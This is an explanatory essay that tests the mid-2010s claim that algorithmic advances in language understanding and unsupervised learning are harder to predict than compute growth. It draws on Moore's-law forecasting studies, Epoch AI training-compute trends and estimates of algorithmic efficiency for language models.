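# Are advances in AI algorithms harder to predict than growth in computing power? The case of language understanding and unsupervised learning

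## The claim, and what "predictable" means in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves as computers get faster and cheaper and as researchers find better algorithms, the step-by-step methods a computer uses to learn from data or solve a problem. In the mid-2010s, many researchers expected computing power to grow on a known schedule. They thought nobody could say when the missing algorithms would be found, especially those for understanding ordinary language and for learning from data that no person had labelled. This difference mattered to anyone planning a product, because a company can estimate how long it will wait for a faster chip but cannot easily schedule a launch around an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

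Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, made a version of this claim on 4 February 2016 in *L'apprentissage Profond* ("Deep Learning"), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in Paris. He began by comparing the brain with computer processors. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each of which has some 10⁴ connections and fires about ten times a second, so it performs roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second. A $3,000 graphics processor performed 8 × 10¹². LeCun first put the gap at a factor of 10,000, then raised it to about a million because the connections between neurons are complicated. A million is about twenty doublings. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common reading of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace), the gap would close in 30 years, around 2045.

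Large errors have little effect on this kind of calculation. A gap of a million is 100 times larger than a gap of 10,000, but at that pace it takes only ten more years to close.

LeCun did not accept 2045 as a forecast of machine intelligence, however, because compute was "not the whole story", Moore's law might not last that long, and researchers did not yet understand the principles of learning. He listed four missing pieces "besides computation": a theory of why deep learning works, a way to join it with reasoning, planning and memory, a single algorithm to combine the different kinds of learning, and an effective way to learn without labels. His essay in the Collège de France's press dossier for the lecture, *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), called the last of these a scientific and mathematical question, not a technological one. There was no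 growth rate from which to calculate a date for solving it. LeCun wrote that it might take many years or several decades, and that in truth we know nothing about it.

LeCun was more hopeful about language. He wrote that progress was rapid, although the deep learning revolution in that field was not yet complete. But he used an example to tie language to the harder problem. Someone who reads that Jean picks up his phone and leaves the room infers that Jean stood up, walked to the door and did not pass through the wall. LeCun thought machines would acquire such common sense by learning without labels, and noted that only some of his colleagues agreed.

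### Grind, insight and the opposite view

LeCun was resisting an old argument, which in short is that Moore's law will bring AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) sets out the steps as Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others used them: Moore's law leads to cheap human-level processors by, for example, 2040, and those processors lead to human-level AI within another 30 years. All the uncertainty about software falls within those 30 years, and the hardware trend provides no evidence for that figure.

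Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Their extreme case was Moore's law, since the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to a smooth curve. Insight is progress that depends on a new idea, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove such a conjecture. AI might be even harder to predict, because Riemann at least stated his conjecture exactly, while nobody knew which insights AI was missing. An argument from Moore's law to AI therefore holds only if the person making it has shown that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that people often skipped this step.

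Progress on a problem is roughly predictable if a method already exists that works badly but gets better with more computing power, because one can then expect progress as computers improve. If no method exists, faster computers have nothing to speed up, and the problem is more like unsolved mathematics than engineering. Much of the disagreement in those years was about which situation language understanding and unlabelled learning were in.

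In a July 2016 interview published by RE•WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, Roland Memisevic attributed the recent success of deep learning to the use of the right kind of hardware, "Period." Memisevic was an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and chief scientist of the start-up Twenty Billion Neurons. Neural networks do many simple calculations at once, but until about 2010, he said, researchers had simulated them on machines that do one thing at a time, and were then surprised by the poor results. Graphics processors, which work in parallel, removed the obstacle. He hardly considered it a challenge to get beyond learning from labels, because such advances were "just bound to happen", at a pace that depended partly on how well hardware scaled up. He suspected that the problem of learning without labels might disappear by itself as networks took on richer tasks such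 as producing language.

Memisevic disagreed with LeCun more strongly than it first appears, because he placed the hard, open research question in hardware and the routine progress in algorithms. He called developing better hardware the biggest challenge in the field, and hoped for chips closer to the brain's design, though nobody had yet worked out how to run the standard training method on them. He called what he predicted "bound to happen" but did not say when.

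### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the mid-2010s claim runs as follows:

1. Computing power grows on a predictable schedule.
2. Algorithms do not.
3. Language understanding and unsupervised learning (learning without labels) needed new algorithms, and more computing power alone would not deliver them.
4. So nobody could date the products that depend on them.

The sections below test each premise in turn. The fourth follows from the second and third, so the first, on the growth of computing power, serves mainly as a contrast. It becomes decisive if the third is false, because a forecaster could then use the hardware curve to predict dates for language understanding, much as Memisevic's view would allow.

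The fourth step also assumes that a product must wait until researchers have solved the underlying problem. The cheque-reading system that LeCun and his colleagues built at Bell Labs in 1995 is a counterexample. It read half of all cheques correctly, declined to read 49% and got 1% wrong, yet banks began using it in 1996. By LeCun's estimate, it came to process 10 to 20% of all cheques written in the United States.

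### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with other examples, often many millions of times. LeCun compared the procedure to walking down a mountain in fog by following the steepest slope.

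Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions. One such operation on a pair of numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. LeCun's calculation instead used a speed, in operations per second. Training compute depends on how many chips a developer buys and how long they run, as well as on their speed, so it can grow faster than chips improve.

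In supervised learning, people have labelled every training example with the right answer, such as "car" or "dog" for a picture. Unsupervised learning uses data without such labels. For instance, a network might be given part of a video and trained to predict the rest. LeCun favoured unsupervised learning partly because it gives the network more information. A label provides between ten and 10,000 bits per example, whereas predicting missing video frames provides millions, and he thought only the latter could train networks with billions of weights.

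A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. This is a form of unsupervised learning that many researchers now call self-supervised learning. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. LeCun's 2016 slides included word prediction, but in the part on language, as a way to turn words into lists of numbers. His examples of unsupervised learning as an unsolved problem were mostly images and video.

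Loss measures how badly a language model predicts. At each position in a text it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. A loss of 2.5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens.

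A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form it is

L = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as compute grows, and b determines how quickly. Take invented values of E = 1.5, a = 2 and b = 0.15, with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP:

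| Training compute (FLOP) | Second term | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.0 | 3.5 | 33 |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the second term. The improvement is regular, and it becomes steadily more expensive.

Researchers can use the same formula to measure improvements in method. Suppose a new training method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²¹ FLOP where the old one needed 10²². Its compute-equivalent gain is 10, and the developer's effective compute, the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, is 10²² FLOP. Algorithmic progress is any change in method or data that reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Defined this way, its rate can be estimated, just as it can for chips.

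### Rate, timing and effect

In this debate, "predictable" can refer to at least three things: the rate of a trend, the timing of a particular advance, or the effect of an advance, meaning what it will make possible. Someone who predicts one of these correctly may still get the others wrong.

Moore's law shows that a trend can hold steady even when the developments behind it are hard to predict. In a 2013 essay on when AI would arrive, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out that the version of the law about single-processor speed broke down in 2004. Chipmakers turned to parallel processors, and the number of computations per dollar kept rising. A forecaster who had extended the overall trend from 2000 would have been about right without knowing when the single-processor trend would end or what would replace it. Algorithmic progress could follow the same pattern. If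 many ideas each contribute a little, overall progress may be fairly steady even if the ideas arrive at irregular times. The second premise would then be wrong about the rate of progress but right about the timing of individual ideas.

The MIRI essay illustrated timing with a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In a lecture in the early 1920s, Hilbert guessed that everyone present would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The transcendence proof came within a few years, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when the essay appeared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the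 company's AI model, Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists in computer-checked proof certified the result a day after the announcement. Hilbert had the order exactly backwards, even though mathematicians could state all three problems precisely. Some of the insight in the Riemann proof also came from a machine, which makes it harder to separate grind from insight.

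Timing is sometimes easier to predict. By 1989, computer chess had improved steadily for two decades. That year, David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen named years between 1992 and 1995, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one answered "Never". But people who simply extended the trend were almost exactly right. They could do this because chess strength was measured on a scale, programs were already improving on it, and the world champion's rating was known. In 2016, unsupervised learning had no agreed scale of that kind.

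Researchers can be sure that an advance will have large effects without knowing what those effects will be. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, to expect a "completely unimaginable explosion" of applications once unsupervised learning advanced, but this forecast didn't specify the applications. LeCun expected a specific effect, common sense, but had no date for it. Using the scaling law with the invented constants above, a developer can calculate before spending any money that 10²² FLOP will bring the loss down to 2.5, but can't calculate whether a model with that loss will be able to summarise a contract or hold a useful conversation with a customer.

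## How regular the growth of computing power has been

The first premise rests on Moore's law, which forecasters can check against decades of price records. Training compute is harder to forecast because it also depends on how much developers spend. Its growth rate has changed sharply at least once.

### Moore's law as a forecast

To find out how far anyone could have trusted such trends in the past, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, beer and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

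y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. On a logarithmic scale, a cost that falls by the same percentage every year moves down in equal steps. The forecast takes the latest cost and extends it at the average past rate.

The model assumes that shocks last. Someone who fits a straight line to past prices expects an unusually expensive year to be followed by a return to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the price ended up, so the errors accumulate:

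expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. (Very short records need a further correction.) The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in estimating the drift, or yearly rate. The effect of this error grows with every year of the forecast, but a longer record makes the error smaller. For a ten-year forecast, the sum in brackets is 30 with five yearly changes on record and 12.7 with 37.

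Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For every possible past date, they estimated μ and K from the preceding six years of data, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Once Farmer and Lafond accounted for this with a single correlation parameter, the same for all 53 technologies, the predicted errors matched the real ones.

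The test was a little easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation parameter to fit the errors and used the full records to exclude technologies that had not improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead.

Their figures for the transistor give an example. The record covers 38 years, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50, so the cost fell by 39% a year and halved about every 17 months, and K is 0.24. The central forecast over ten years is a fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. With correlated shocks, the error has a standard deviation of 1.15 on the logarithmic scale, and two standard deviations correspond to a factor of ten. The 95% band therefore runs from about 15 times cheaper to about 1,500 times cheaper. The band is wide, but transistors get ten times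 cheaper every 4.6 years at the average rate, so if the actual cost is at the edge of the band, the central forecast is off by less than five years of progress.

In LeCun's 2016 calculation, computers had to improve by a factor of a million to match the brain, which would take 30 years. With the same parameters as before, the central forecast for a millionfold fall in transistor cost is 28 years, and the forecast band runs from about 20 to about 40 years. Farmer and Lafond did not test forecasts this far ahead, and transistor cost is only a proxy for computing speed per dollar.

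Transistors were also unusually steady for a technology improving so fast. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster generally had larger shocks, and one improving as fast as the transistor would typically have a K of about 0.40. DNA sequencing improved even faster, with a drift of −0.84, but much less steadily, with a K of 0.83. Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to choose Moore's law as their extreme case of predictable "grind".

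A forecast by date also assumes that the industry keeps growing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared Moore's law with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Across 51 products and technologies, the two laws forecast costs about equally well, because cumulative production usually grew at a steady exponential rate. If costs depend more on production than on time, and production growth slows, costs will fall later than Moore's law predicts.

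### How fast AI chips improve

For AI chips, the growth rate depends on what one measures. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the graphics processors that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, sold for data centres from the mid-2000s through 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, doubled every 1.4 years. Memory size and the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, arithmetic speed would grow about 130 times at these rates, but memory only eight times. A chip that has to wait for data cannot use its full speed, so the growth in arithmetic speed overstates the gain for some uses.

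Buyers care more about performance per dollar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A forecast for a single year therefore depends heavily on when a new generation reaches the market. The figures use the peak speeds that manufacturers specify, and real programs run more slowly.

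### Why training compute is a different quantity

Training compute is the product of four factors:

training compute = performance per dollar × money spent on chips × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved

A developer who buys four times as many of the same chips and runs them for twice as long gets eight times the training compute without any progress in chip design.

Epoch AI separated these contributions for the largest training runs since 2018. The speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for about 40% and longer runs for the remaining third. Better hardware also explains a minority of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers, and higher spending explains the rest. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*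 (2025), their performance doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar rose by about 26% a year.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

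The arithmetic is sound, since a factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take 62 months, about the time between the two systems. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error in the ratio would only move the doubling time to 3.1 or 3.7 months. But even small changes in the doubling time matter when extending the trend. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, quotes the post's original wording, which gave 3.5 months. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.5 months implies growth of about 145,000-fold, compared with about 205,000-fold for 3.4 months.

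### Why the first trend broke

Growth did not continue at that pace. Epoch AI later estimated the training compute of a much larger set of models, chosen for being highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used. From 2010 to May 2024, their training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), or about 1,200-fold over five years. This set is not quite comparable to OpenAI's, which included only the largest runs, but growth slowed among the largest runs too. Epoch AI found that among models in the top ten by training compute when they were released, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018, or 1,300-fold over five years.

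The computing power used in training grew quickly partly because it started from a low level. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics processors. By 2014 to 2016, according to OpenAI, large projects were using 10 to 100 processors, and new techniques then let researchers split a training run across many more. A laboratory can make experiments this small ten times larger with equipment it already owns or can easily afford. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that this easy growth ended at around 10²² FLOP, when developers began to need large dedicated clusters.

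Estimates of growth also depended on the choice of endpoint. AlphaGo Zero was unusual for its time because it used most of its compute to generate its own training data by playing simulated games against itself. When Epoch AI included it and a related program, AlphaGo Master, growth looked faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3 times a year.

Cost would have stopped the trend in any case. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars. A 3.4-month doubling time multiplies training compute by 11.5 a year. If the hardware for a run cost $5 million at the start, performance per dollar rose 50% a year and runs stayed the same length, a single run would have needed about $135 billion of hardware after five years. After six, it would have needed about $1 trillion, which was OpenAI's estimate of the whole world's annual hardware budget. OpenAI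 acknowledged that cost would eventually limit growth, but thought the trend might last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

### How well the later trend has held

Epoch AI checked the slower trend, growth of four times a year, against language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth at that rate would give about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extending the 2018 trend from GPT-3 would have given nearly 3 × 10²⁶, about 14 times that estimate.

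This is a weaker test than Farmer and Lafond's, because Epoch AI estimated the rate of four partly from the same models used to test it. With data only up to June 2020, the fitted rate was 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten. At those rates, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 fell within that range, but a developer budgeting for a cluster would have faced a ninefold difference in cost.

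The latest figure is higher again. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for the same trend.

| Trend | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2017 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
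| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 (Epoch AI) | 4.1× | about 1,200× |
| Top-ten models after 2018 (Epoch AI) | 4.2× | about 1,300× |
| Leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | about 3,100× |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | about 7× |

Differences this large directly affect any forecast of AI timelines based on compute. Recent estimates also rest on less information, because the main developers no longer publish the size of their training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI could estimate by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by about 4.3 times a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives rough guesses of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028.

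Developers do not always train the largest model they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, which gave developers some reason to be careful. A company's total computing power can therefore keep growing while its largest training run stays the same size.

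### Limits in 2026

Demand for computing power exceeded supply in 2026. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering use of its models at busy hours and that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free capacity. By May, the hourly price of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips were still improving, but customers who rented them paid more for the same work. A product team can therefore forecast hardware progress well and still get its budget wrong, at least for a year or two.

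The supply of computing power is slow to respond to demand, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A shortage of memory chips and local opposition to new data centres also make expansion harder. The long construction time helps forecasters, since most of the large sites that will open in the next two years are already planned or under way. For example, Epoch AI expects that by January 2028 Meta's Hyperion site will have more than twice the computing capacity of the largest known data centre of 2026.

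The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip manufacturing and energy production could support the current growth rate of compute per model until around 2030.

Growth from longer training runs will probably end sooner. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and projects that they will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from a factor of five a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips.

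That would take a great deal of money. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, which increasingly depend on borrowing. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that together they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the total. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the industry would then have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than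 $7 trillion in 2029.

Whether investors will pay depends largely on revenue. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. They could not tell whether this was a temporary jump from AI programming tools or the start of a longer period of unusual growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 analysis, has to order computing power before knowing the answer. According to Tech Brew, he would rather lose some customers for a while than order too much and bankrupt the company.

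Spending plans are fairly reliable over a few months. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected first-quarter capital spending of $155.1 billion, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the actual figure at $156.1 billion. There is no comparably steady record over several years from which to extrapolate.

The first premise is therefore right about hardware over a few years. A company can reasonably expect a dollar to buy about twice as much chip performance in two years, though the improvement may arrive all at once with a new generation of chips. Training compute grows at that rate only if spending and the length of training runs stay constant. It would then grow about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 3,100-fold if the trend since 2020 continued. Nearly all of the difference depends on how much investors are willing to spend.

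## How fast algorithms improve, and how uncertain the figures are

According to the second premise, algorithms do not improve on a predictable schedule. Testing this requires knowing how fast they have improved, which is harder to measure than the progress of chips. Anyone can record a chip's price and speed, but researchers see only that models improved while developers also trained them with more compute. They estimate how much the extra compute contributed and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Because the estimate is obtained by subtraction, it includes any errors in the other figures. If researchers underestimate how much the extra compute helped, algorithmic progress looks faster than it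 was.

### Two ways of measuring

The simpler method tracks the training compute needed to reach one level of performance. A researcher finds the first model that reached that level, then the model that has since reached it with the least compute. If the first model used 10²² FLOP in 2020 and the most efficient model of 2024 used 10²⁰, the requirement fell a hundredfold in four years, or 3.2-fold a year. This calculation needs no theory of how performance depends on compute. But few models perform close to any one level, and another level may give a different rate.

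The alternative is to add a term for the date to a scaling law and fit it to the recorded results of many models at once. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this method averages over many levels of performance, but needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The same post describes a problem of definition that affects both methods. Progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured by how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the best model of 2024, or by how much less the 2024 algorithms would need to match the best model of 2020. If the new algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten in small training runs and a factor of 100 in large ones, the first measure may be near 100 and the second near ten.

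### Early results from image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 popular open-source models to see how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves about 11-fold over the same period. The two gains multiply, so together they would have made AlexNet's accuracy nearly 500 times cheaper to reach. Hernandez and Brown also said they would take a gain of only 2× every five years as a sign of a slowdown.

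Their result depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet's performance as the level to match. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold with the level chosen. If the level is easy to reach, early models can get there with a little more compute, so newer algorithms appear to save little. If it is very hard to reach, early algorithms might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms.

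Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to the published results of more than a hundred image-recognition models, relating accuracy to compute, the number of training images and the year. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would give a 650-fold gain, far more than the 44-fold gain at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Halving every 25 months would give a tenfold gain, and halving every four months would give a two-million-fold gain.

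### The main estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. Their formula splits a model's loss into a part due to its limited size and a part due to its limited training data, and lets both shrink over time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−g·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−h·t)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and t the number of years since a reference date. The exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as the model or the dataset grows. The rates g and h describe how quickly it falls each year when neither grows. Most versions leave out the constant E, the loss that no amount of compute removes, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Including it made little difference to the results.

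In this formula, a year of progress has the same effect as using a larger model and more data. The effective model size doubles every (α/g) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data every (β/h) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(model size) + 1/T(data)

where each T is a doubling time. Take invented values of 24 months for model size and 12 months for data. Effective compute then doubles every eight months, which is the same as saying that the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

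Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. About 230 had all the information the formula requires. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. To choose among some 90 versions of the formula, Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the rest and checked how well it predicted the left-out result. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

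Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year. Their estimate implies that algorithms contributed a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. They warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Using a different method, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

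The 2.8× figure also includes some improvement in training data. If a developer removes junk from the training text and the model then learns as much from half as many tokens, the formula counts that gain the same way as one from a better training method. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of gain.

### Why the same study has two intervals

The published paper's abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, while Epoch AI's summary of the research gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A 95% interval is normally wider than a 90% interval for the same quantity, so the two must differ in something besides confidence level.

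The narrower interval comes from the preprint of March 2024, where the preferred formula gave 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This covers the statistical uncertainty that remains if the formula is right. The preprint also pooled the results of the ten best formulas, which gave 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. For the published version, Ho and colleagues pooled all the formulas they compared and got 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Their abstract quotes this wider range, which also covers uncertainty about which formula to use. (The abstract calls it a 90% interval and the main text a 95% interval.)

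Ho later attributed the wider interval to updated data, but most of the difference comes from quoting the pooled result in the abstract, since the pooled interval was already almost as wide in the preprint. The updated data did change the estimate from the preferred formula alone, which became 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

Compounding makes the choice of interval important for forecasts:

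| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | about 1.1 billion× |
| 5 months | 5.3× | about 4,100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | about 20× |
| 22 months | 1.5× | about 7× |

At the slow end, algorithms improve about as fast as chip performance per dollar has since 2023. At the eight-month rate, they improve much faster than chips but more slowly than training compute has grown.

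The fast end of the range is hard to believe. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If the compute needed had halved every two months, a developer could have matched it three years later with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, only two to three times what training AlexNet took in 2012. That 260,000-fold gain would be far beyond anything in the data. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of such fast rates and reported them for transparency.

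Readers of a summary may not realise how much the reported range depends on which interval is quoted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2 to 6× a year. That matches the preprint's narrower interval, which converts to 1.8 to 6.3× a year. The interval in the published abstract converts to 1.5 to 64× a year.

### Newer estimates

Researchers have since tried other kinds of data, partly because loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what current models can do. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked how the cost of running a model through a test at a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that offered the best combinations of price and score.

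Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the computing. The price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, the researchers were left with a 3.2-fold annual fall (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). The figure was almost the same for a set of competition mathematics problems.

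This estimate depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those with the best combinations of price and score, they found no clear progress on the science questions. The rate also varied with the models' scores. Before adjusting for competition or hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

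*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares this figure of about 3× a year with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. These correspond to halving times of 7½, eight and six months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of using a model, Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train one, and Amodei did not publish a calculation with his guess.

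Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to training compute but replaced loss with test scores. A single test is useful only for a short time, since early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. The overlap between tests makes this possible: if some models took both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. They then assumed that

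capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained four models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

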